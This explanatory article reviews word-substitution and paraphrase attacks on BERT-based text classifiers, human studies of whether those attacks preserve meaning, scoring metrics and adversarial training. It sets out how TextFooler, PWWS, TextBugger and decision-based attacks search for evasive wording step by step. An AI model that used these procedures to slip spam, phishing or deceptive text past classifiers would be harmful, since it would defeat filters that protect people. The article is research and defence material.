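# Do adversarial training and attack detection protect text classifiers against meaning-preserving attacks?

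## What is a meaning-preserving attack, and how is a defence scored?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that flag abusive comments or sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Text classifiers can be easy to mislead. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) quote a line from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, correctly labels the line negative. When "film" is changed to "films", the same classifier labels it positive.

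The second sentence is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model that classified the original correctly misclassifies the new version. The attack is meaning-preserving if the altered text still means the same thing to a human reader and deserves the same label. One common defence, adversarial training, trains the model on altered inputs, or altered word vectors, chosen to raise its error. Another, detection, uses a separate test to flag incoming text as adversarial, so that the system can reject it, repair it or pass it to a person. *RTD-Guard* (2026), for example, looks for words that seem to have replaced others. How well either defence appears to work depends a good deal on the attack and on how success is measured.

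### From words to a label

A text classifier first has to turn words into numbers. In the older design, described by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, every word in a fixed dictionary has its own word vector (or embedding), a list of often a couple of hundred numbers, and all other words share a single "unknown" vector. Words that turn up in similar sentences end up with similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. For example, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TextBugger* that "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some sets of vectors.

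BERT splits rare words into pieces, and the vector it computes for each piece depends on the rest of the sentence. It learned to compute these vectors by predicting hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text. Developers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples.

At the far end the model produces one number per category, called a logit. A larger logit means stronger support for that category. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

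$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive". The probabilities are then about 0.82 and 0.18, and the classifier returns "negative", the more probable label. An attacker who wants "positive" has to push the probability of "negative" below 0.5. A change of wording that lowers it from 0.82 to 0.70 doesn't change the label, but an attacker who can read the probabilities learns that the change helps and can build on it. Most of the attacks below rely on this feedback.

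### The formal definition

Research on adversarial examples began with images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, using calculus to find the direction of each change. Text cannot be adjusted this finely. A slightly altered word vector is usually not the vector of any word, and the nearest real word may be irrelevant, as Gao and colleagues note. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts.

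Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, settle for two conditions. For a text $X$ and a model $F$, a valid adversarial example $X_{\text{adv}}$ satisfies

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score that the tester will accept. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write the first condition slightly differently: the new label must differ from the true one. The two versions agree whenever the model was right to begin with.

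In practice, Sim is usually computed with a neural network. The Universal Sentence Encoder, for example, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. This score is used in place of a human judgement of meaning, and researchers disagree about how well it matches one.

Morris and colleagues prefer a more general definition, in which an adversarial example fools the model and also meets a list of constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's situation. Someone slipping a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who trade pirated documents may not mind if a file looks doctored. A meaning-preserving attack must also preserve the correct label, and Morris and colleagues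 point out that keeping the meaning does not always do this. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### How a word-substitution attack searches

A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has roughly $10^{34}$ versions, far too many to try, so an attack needs a search strategy. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running such attacks, breaks every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating changes and a search method. Named attacks often differ mainly in one or two of these parts.

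Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that replaces single words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. Its search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time and never goes back.

1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, queries the model, and records how far the probability of the true label $Y$ falls: $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
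2. List candidates. For the highest-ranked word it collects up to 50 nearest neighbours, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together. Jin and colleagues put the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7. (Morris and colleagues report it as 0.5.)
3. Filter. It discards candidates of a different part of speech, puts each remaining one into the sentence, and discards those that bring the sentence similarity below $\epsilon$.
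4. Swap. It queries the model with each surviving version. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the true label's probability most, and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

The attack fails on a text if it runs out of words to change before the label flips. Jin and colleagues describe step 3 as comparing each new version with the original sentence, but their pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far. If the attack follows the pseudocode, a text could drift some way from the original through a series of individually acceptable changes.

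In one example, TextFooler attacked the line "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction. On a set of one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT model from 86.0% to 11.5%. It used 166 queries per text and changed about one word in six.

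The attack succeeds mainly because of the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The classifier evidently relies on a small number of words in each text, which the ranking identifies.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the greedy search but uses BERT to generate replacements. It ranks words by masking rather than deleting them, then uses BERT to predict which words would fit in each position. The original word stays visible during prediction, because with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would be just as likely to predict "dog". BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms afterwards. Against a BERT model for Yelp reviews, it changed 4.1% of the words and used 273 queries per text, compared with 12.8% and 743 for TextFooler.

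PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. It can also replace a name with another of the same kind, such as one place name with another. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), the attack first finds the best substitute for every word. It then orders the replacements by how much each substitute lowers the model's probability, multiplied by a weight for how much the model depends on the original word. Replacing the single word "funny" with "laughable" changed the model's prediction for one film review from 97% positive to 75% negative.

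### Typos and rewrites

Other attacks change individual letters. DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells words important to the classifier's prediction by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. For example, "A special place in my heart" becomes "a special place in my herat". A reader easily recognises the intended word, but a model whose fixed vocabulary lacks "herat" represents it with a generic "unknown" vector and loses whatever "heart" contributed to the prediction.

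TextBugger mixes typos with word substitution. It finds the sentences that matter most to the classifier's prediction, then the most important words within them. It tries five changes to each word, such as "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly" for "foolish", and keeps the one that most lowers the true label's probability. Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate with it on film reviews against Amazon's commercial text-analysis service. A spell-checker placed in front of the classifier can undo many typo attacks, which is one reason Ren and colleagues ruled out misspellings.

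Rewriting attacks rephrase whole sentences or passages. Early versions used machine-translation systems to produce the paraphrases. Attackers now usually use a large language model, and sometimes need only ask it for a rewrite. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models paraphrased truthful and deceptive statements so that a classifier would mistake each kind for the other. The models were told to keep the meaning and had up to ten attempts per statement. Each new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's response to them. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) similarly uses language models to attack other language models, which now often classify text without any task-specific training.

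A rewrite leaves no list of swapped words to check against a synonym dictionary. That matters for defences built around such lists.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much of the model they need to see. *TextHacker* (2022) sets out the usual division.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each word's vector. HotFlip is the best-known gradient-guided attack on text. Such attacks are fast, but *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense, while swaps suggested by a masked language model such as BERT stay much more readable and still succeed.

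A score-based attacker can only send texts to the classifier and read back the class probabilities. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug work this way, as does one version of TextBugger (the other uses gradients). This assumption is plausible because commercial services have often returned confidence scores along with the label.

A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Step 1 of TextFooler then gets almost no information, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label. An attacker can instead start from a text that is already misclassified and work back towards the original. According to *TextHacker*, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces many words with random synonyms until the label changes, however badly the text reads, and then uses a genetic algorithm to bring the result closer to the original. *HQA-Attack*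 (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts the same way, restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label, and then looks for better synonyms for the words that are still changed. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

An attacker with no access to the target model can alter texts to fool a model of their own and hope that they also fool the target. Word substitution works only moderately well for this. Jin and colleagues gave a simpler network film reviews that had been altered to fool BERT, and it still labelled 84.1% of them correctly.

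Knowing how a defence works is different from having access to the model. TextFooler is a fixed attack, meaning that it follows the same steps against any defence. Because it queries the defended model, the defence affects which words it chooses, but not how the attack is designed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker may know and change. Against a classifier with a detector, an adaptive attacker could search for text that changes the label without triggering the detector, instead of text that only changes the label.

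Adaptive attacks are the accepted standard for testing defences, but researchers often carry them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests. They found that no single strategy would have worked against every defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

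### Counting the damage

Li and colleagues score each model in their benchmark of defences on four measures. A later benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), uses the same four.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still labels correctly after the attack has tried to alter each one.
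- Attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the model gets wrong.
- Number of queries is how many times, on average, the attack consults the model per text. A higher number means a costlier attack.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Suppose an undefended model labels 92 of 100 test texts correctly. The attack skips the other 8 because the model already gets them wrong. It makes the model mislabel 69 of the 92, which leaves 23 correct. The table compares this model with a hypothetical defended one.

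| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 92 | 80 |
| Broken by the attack | 69 | 56 |
| Correct after the attack | 23 | 24 |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 23% | 24% |
| Attack success rate | 69/92 = 75% | 56/80 = 70% |
| Queries per attacked text | 300 | 450 |

With the defence, one more text out of 100 survives the attack, but the classifier makes twelve more mistakes on ordinary input. The five-point fall in attack success rate therefore overstates the benefit. The attack also needs 50% more queries, which helps if queries cost money or attract attention but does little to stop a patient attacker.

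The three percentages are tied together, so any two of them give the third:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

This formula can be used to check published figures. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, an undefended DeBERTa model (a successor to BERT) has a clean accuracy of 95.22% on a set of short film reviews and 8.57% under TextFooler. The formula gives a success rate of 91.00%, matching the paper's figure.

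All of these numbers except clean accuracy also depend on how much freedom the attack has. Without limits, some attacks will change every word in a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore require a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, allow no more than 50 synonyms per word, and limit changes to 30% of the words in short news items or 10% in long film reviews. They also cap the queries at 50 times the number of words in the text. Loosening any of these limits tends to lower accuracy under attack, even if the model stays the same.

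Accuracy under attack also falls when a tester counts several attacks together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by the one that did best against it. Suppose that a typo attack breaks 50 of the 92 texts above, including 10 of the 23 that the first attack could not break. The undefended model's accuracy is then 23% under the first attack, 42% under the typo attack, and 13% when the attacker can use either.

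## Do the attacks used in tests keep the meaning?

TextFooler can try more than a hundred versions of a single text, too many for people to check, so it uses a similarity score to estimate whether each version keeps the original meaning. Since 2020, several research teams have shown texts produced by such attacks to people. These readers mostly did not think the meaning had been preserved, but for some attacks they still gave the right label. Researchers disagree about how fragile text classifiers are largely because some asked readers about the meaning and others asked about the label.

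### How a program checks meaning

Both of the usual checks use cosine similarity. The word-level check compares the vectors of the original word and its replacement. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart. The sentence-level check compares the sentence-encoder vectors of the original and altered texts. In TextFooler, it covers only the swapped word and the seven words on either side.

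The minimum scores vary widely between attacks. The table gives the settings for four, as listed by Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT's suggestions.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
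| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | none | 0.2 |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | none | 0.936 |

TextFooler's similarity check is looser than its minimum of 0.878 suggests. Hauser and colleagues found that the attack compares each new version with the previous one, as its pseudocode indicates, not with the original text. When they kept both minimums but made the attack compare with the original, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% against a BERT news classifier and from 90% to 49% against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. With the minimums raised to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%. The classifiers were the same throughout, so a published success rate depends heavily on the tester's choice of threshold.

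### What readers made of the changes

Morris and colleagues tried to find where the threshold should be. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar two texts were, but two long reviews that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the reviewer's opinion. Morris and colleagues instead showed people the two versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Ten crowd workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and there were 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset.

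They proposed an average rating of 4, or "agree", as the bar for a valid example. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of altered texts, averaged 2.70. In one TextFooler example, a film review's "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". The classifier labelled both altered reviews negative, which is arguably correct, but the test counts both labels as errors.

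The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people hardly ever make. Across 3,115 examples, the rule that catches phrases like "a grates, lanky flick" found 20 errors in the originals and 294 in the altered versions. Crowd workers who saw a mixture of real and altered one-sentence reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

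Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but with limits based on human judgement. They asked people which word pairs could replace each other and set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. This figure isn't comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because they used a different sentence encoder. TFAdjusted also rejects any swap that LanguageTool flags.

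| BERT classifier for | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On these datasets, and on two others that test whether one sentence follows from another, the attacks' success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The word-similarity minimum caused most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the success rate on the one-sentence reviews rose to 52.9%. The rate was 28.7% without the sentence check and only 11.6% without the grammar check.

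The same experiment showed that Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the one reported for GeneticAttack because TextFooler's limits were looser. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search was slightly stronger, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

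Hauser and colleagues object to the strict thresholds because people accept many swaps that score below 0.9 or 0.98. TFAdjusted excludes these swaps, so its success rate may underestimate how often an attacker could succeed while keeping the meaning.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion by asking people about individual word swaps from the four attacks in the first table. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps inside an 11-word window of text. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 to 7 for whether the change preserved the meaning. Such crowd ratings are themselves a little unreliable. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, and the researchers had to add an explanation.

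TextFooler kept the meaning best of the four attacks. With the surrounding words visible, 24% of its swaps had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE came last even though it sets the highest minimum for sentence similarity, which suggests that such a minimum is a weak safeguard on its own.

Most altered texts contain several swaps. Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid texts as

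$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, $q$ is the share of single swaps that people accepted, and $N$ is the largest number of swaps allowed. With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps about 6%, and a text with three about 1.4%. Averaged over the actual numbers of swaps, about 4% of TextFooler's successes come out as valid, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is where the paper's headline figure comes from, that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning.

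That range is an estimate, not a count of texts that people rejected. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the true share of valid texts is probably even lower, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. However, some sentences are easier to reword than others, so good swaps probably cluster to some extent, which would raise the share. In the extreme case where a quarter of all texts contain only good swaps and the rest contain only bad ones, $q$ is 0.25 and a quarter of the texts are valid, however many swaps each contains, whereas the formula gives 1.6% for texts with three swaps. The definition of a valid text is also strict, because one doubtful word disqualifies a text even if any reader would still give it the right label.

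### Why the filters let bad swaps through

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the replacement words. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the attack pools all the senses. In "I highly recommend it", it can replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, or with "urge", which belongs to a different sense. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news stories, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense, such as "lineage" for "blood" in a sentence about a scientist analysing a politician's blood.

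A program assigned the word senses in that count, so some of the 75.4% may be its mistakes. But the human ratings support the same conclusion. Hauser's crowd workers gave PWWS's substitutions an average of 3.83 out of 7 when they saw only the two words, and 2.70 when they saw them in context.

Attacks that don't use a dictionary choose from worse candidates. Among 30 candidates drawn from the counter-fitted vectors, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong sense. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms and an occasional antonym. About 27 to 29 of every 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee call these mostly unrelated, but they relied on WordNet, which is a narrow standard for which words can replace others, and had no human judges check the candidates.

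A filter could in principle rescue a bad candidate list. Chiang and Lee tested the usual ones:

- Word similarity reliably separates synonyms from antonyms. It is poor at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, and it ranks other forms of the same word ("vote" and "voted") above true synonyms.
- Sentence similarity barely reacts to a few changed words. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news story with random common words, the score mostly stayed above 0.80. Replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms.
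- LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. In 1,039 correct sentences Chiang and Lee deliberately spoiled an average of 4.37 verbs each, and the checker reported 0.97 errors.

Together, these weaknesses also cast doubt on TFAdjusted. A high word-similarity minimum favours replacing a word with another form of itself, and the grammar checker often misses the resulting errors. Chiang and Lee show a TFAdjusted example in which "world oil market" has become "world oil marketed". Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduces no grammatical errors, but they counted errors with the same tool they used to filter them out.

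### Does the label survive?

For a classifier, keeping the label matters more than keeping the exact meaning, and some of the attacks do better by that standard. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi et al. conclude that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class, but participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

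Results varied widely between attacks. People correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly different from their score on the originals. They correctly labelled 74.8% of PWWS's texts and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. For BAE and CLARE, another attack that uses a language model's suggestions, the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative.

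TextFooler's result and the estimate that only about 4% of its successes are valid seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants whether TextFooler's texts preserved the original meaning, and the average rating was 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4, between "somehow" and "almost". A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably hostile. A meaning-preserving attack has to keep both the label and the meaning, and TextFooler often fails to keep the meaning even though it usually keeps the label.

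Readers also judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A phishing email with odd vocabulary may get past the filter but fail to fool its recipient, while clumsy wording doesn't matter in a text that only a machine will process.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check the labels of the examples in their benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five language-understanding tasks and kept only examples that also fooled two other models. They dropped word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled the remaining examples, and at least four had to agree on the original label. About 10% of the generated examples passed all these checks. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the low share to changed meanings and confused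 annotators, though the automatic filters account for part of it.

More recent attacks still often change the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate above 99% with high automatic similarity scores. For fact-checking claims altered to fool an adversarially trained model, the semantic score averaged 0.84 out of 1. Human judges examined a sample, nearly all of it from that setting, and found that 7% of the altered claims kept their meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. Substituting words without changing the meaning is hard in fact-checking, because a single changed word can make a true claim false.

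Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o assess altered one-sentence film reviews from five decision-based attacks, including HQA-Attack. The attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.2% on the paper's measure of whether the label survived, while GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. A language model is cheaper than a panel of readers, but it is also a text classifier. If an altered review fooled both GPT-4o and the target, it would be counted as invalid even though it is a more serious failure.

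Human checks by an attack's own designers also call for some caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues count two human judges in the original TextFooler study and six in the PWWS study. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four, along with ChatGPT, and concluded that its attack preserves meaning well.

### What invalid examples do to a test

If most of the altered texts are invalid, accuracy under attack understates a classifier's robustness. Some of the labels counted as errors are reasonable for texts whose meaning has changed, and others are for texts that no longer make sense. Hauser and colleagues conclude from this that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest.

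Another problem is that a defence tested on such examples may make a model better at coping with rare and misplaced words without making it better at handling competent paraphrases. Hauser and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to insert words that are rare in the classifier's training data. In the news data, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. For Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

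Their own defence exploits this. During training, it picks up to 40% of the words in each text, choosing those that matter most to the prediction, and replaces them with random words whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.5. It trains the model on both the original and the altered text. To classify a text, the defence makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, and adds up the logits. Both steps leave very common words alone. The training step alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. With both steps, the rate fell to 3.9% on news and 4.4% on Yelp, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one point.

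The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, but only after the researchers had restricted both attacks to swaps with a word similarity above 0.5. On news, that restriction alone had cut PWWS's success rate from 65% to 16% with no defence. More seriously, the researchers ran the attacks against the trained model alone and applied the defence's second step, random replacement, only to the finished texts. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, and they leave that test to others. The figures below 5% show that further random changes easily undo the attacks' successes, which is a good reason to suspect that the text is damaged, but they don't show how the complete defence would hold up against an attacker who could query it.

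From 9,595 one-sentence reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered the model's clean accuracy, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model noticeably harder to attack, on average over five training runs. TFAdjusted's examples were better, but there were also nine times fewer of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether quality or quantity explains the difference in accuracy.

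Detectors raise a similar worry, since they may be spotting damaged text rather than attacks as such. In *Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual limits of two attacks with an automatic quality score. A detector that looks for improbable wording then caught 32% of the examples, down from 37%. Nobody checked by hand whether the higher-scoring texts were better.

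Some attacks do keep the meaning. TFAdjusted still succeeded on 10.6% of the one-sentence reviews, with changes that readers on average agreed had kept the meaning. One of these changed "film" to "films" and reversed BERT's classification of the Philip Glass review. A spammer who can send a thousand messages doesn't need a high success rate. The models that Wang and colleagues tested also did badly on the examples that had passed the team's filters. The average score of ELECTRA, a strong language model of the time, fell from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69. This drop shows that models share failures on texts that people still label correctly, but it isn't an attack success rate, because the benchmark deliberately collects examples that had already fooled other models, along with trick questions written by people.

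Writers can also change a sentence in many more ways than swapping single words under strict limits. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would fare against full paraphrases that kept the meaning. Language models can now write fluent paraphrases in large numbers, but these also need to be checked for changes in meaning. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) describes 23 persuasion techniques that a language model used to rewrite factual claims. The researchers manually checked 690 of the rewritten claims and dropped eight techniques because, for each one, no more than 80% of the claims kept their original verdict of true or false. Among claims rewritten with the other fifteen techniques, 90.22% kept it.

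## How does adversarial training for text work?

The main methods of adversarial training either replace words, using an attack such as TextFooler, or change the vectors that represent the words. Changing the vectors is much faster but can produce inputs that don't correspond to any text.

### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a classifier, the loss is usually $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to "negative" for a negative review, the loss is 0.20. If rewording the review lowers that probability to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.92.

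Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original texts. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each text:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of versions of text $x$ that the defender wants the model to withstand, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation keeps the model fixed and searches for the version with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model so that this version gets the right label. The two steps must alternate throughout training because each adjustment can change which version has the highest loss.

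With images, the inner step is fairly easy. Ordinary training already computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and the same calculation shows which way to nudge each pixel.

Words can't be changed by small amounts, only replaced, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the number of altered versions of a text as $(M+1)^N - 1$, where $N$ is the number of words and $M$ is the number of substitutes for each. Each position has $M+1$ options, and one combination is the original text. With 50 substitutes per word, two words have 2,600 altered versions and three words have 132,650.

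Even a greedy search is slow. TextFooler took about 4.8 hours to attack 1,000 long film reviews in Yoo and Qi's test. At that speed, one pass through their 20,000 training reviews would take about four days, and training would require new adversarial examples as the model changed.

A search that misses the worst version also underestimates the loss that the formula is supposed to minimise. A model can reach a low training loss and still have adversarial examples that the search never found. (Training with interval bounds, a method that aims at proofs, errs in the other direction by overestimating the loss.)

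### Adding attacked texts to the training data

The simplest method is augmentation, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common one for text. The defender trains a classifier in the usual way, attacks it, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains again. Running the attack only once limits the computation needed. But the new examples are ones that fooled the old model, and the procedure doesn't search for weaknesses in the new one.

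Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), repeats the attack as the model changes:

1. Train the model on the original texts for one epoch, which is one full pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack them one by one. If the attack fails on a text, skip it and try another. Stop when the number of successful adversarial examples equals 20% of the training set, or when there are no texts left to try.
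3. Train for one epoch on the original and altered texts together, giving the two losses equal weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model. Yoo and Qi ran three of these adversarial epochs.

Methods for images usually generate new examples for every batch, the small group of training items that a model processes between updates. Yoo and Qi considered this impractical for text because many attacks need a second neural network to check similarity or suggest words, and it takes up graphics-processor memory that the classifier also needs. A2T instead generates examples once per epoch. They are somewhat out of date by the end of the epoch, but much less so than with a single round of augmentation. In a test on film reviews, attacking 20% of the training data produced a more robust model than attacking larger shares.

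To make repeated attacks affordable, A2T uses a faster version of TextFooler. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes 200 queries for a 200-word review before the attack has changed anything. A2T processes the text once, computes the gradient of the loss for every word vector, and ranks each word by the size of its gradient:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of word $x_i$, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. A large result means that small changes to the vector would strongly affect the loss. This only estimates the effect of replacing the word, but it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Changing only the ranking method cut the time for 1,000 reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. The full A2T attack, which also replaces the large sentence encoder with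 a smaller one, took 5,988 seconds.

That is still slow. Collecting examples equal to 20% of 20,000 reviews means attacking at least 4,000 of them, which takes nearly seven hours per epoch at the measured speed on the same hardware. As the model becomes more robust, the attack fails more often, so collecting enough examples requires attacking more texts.

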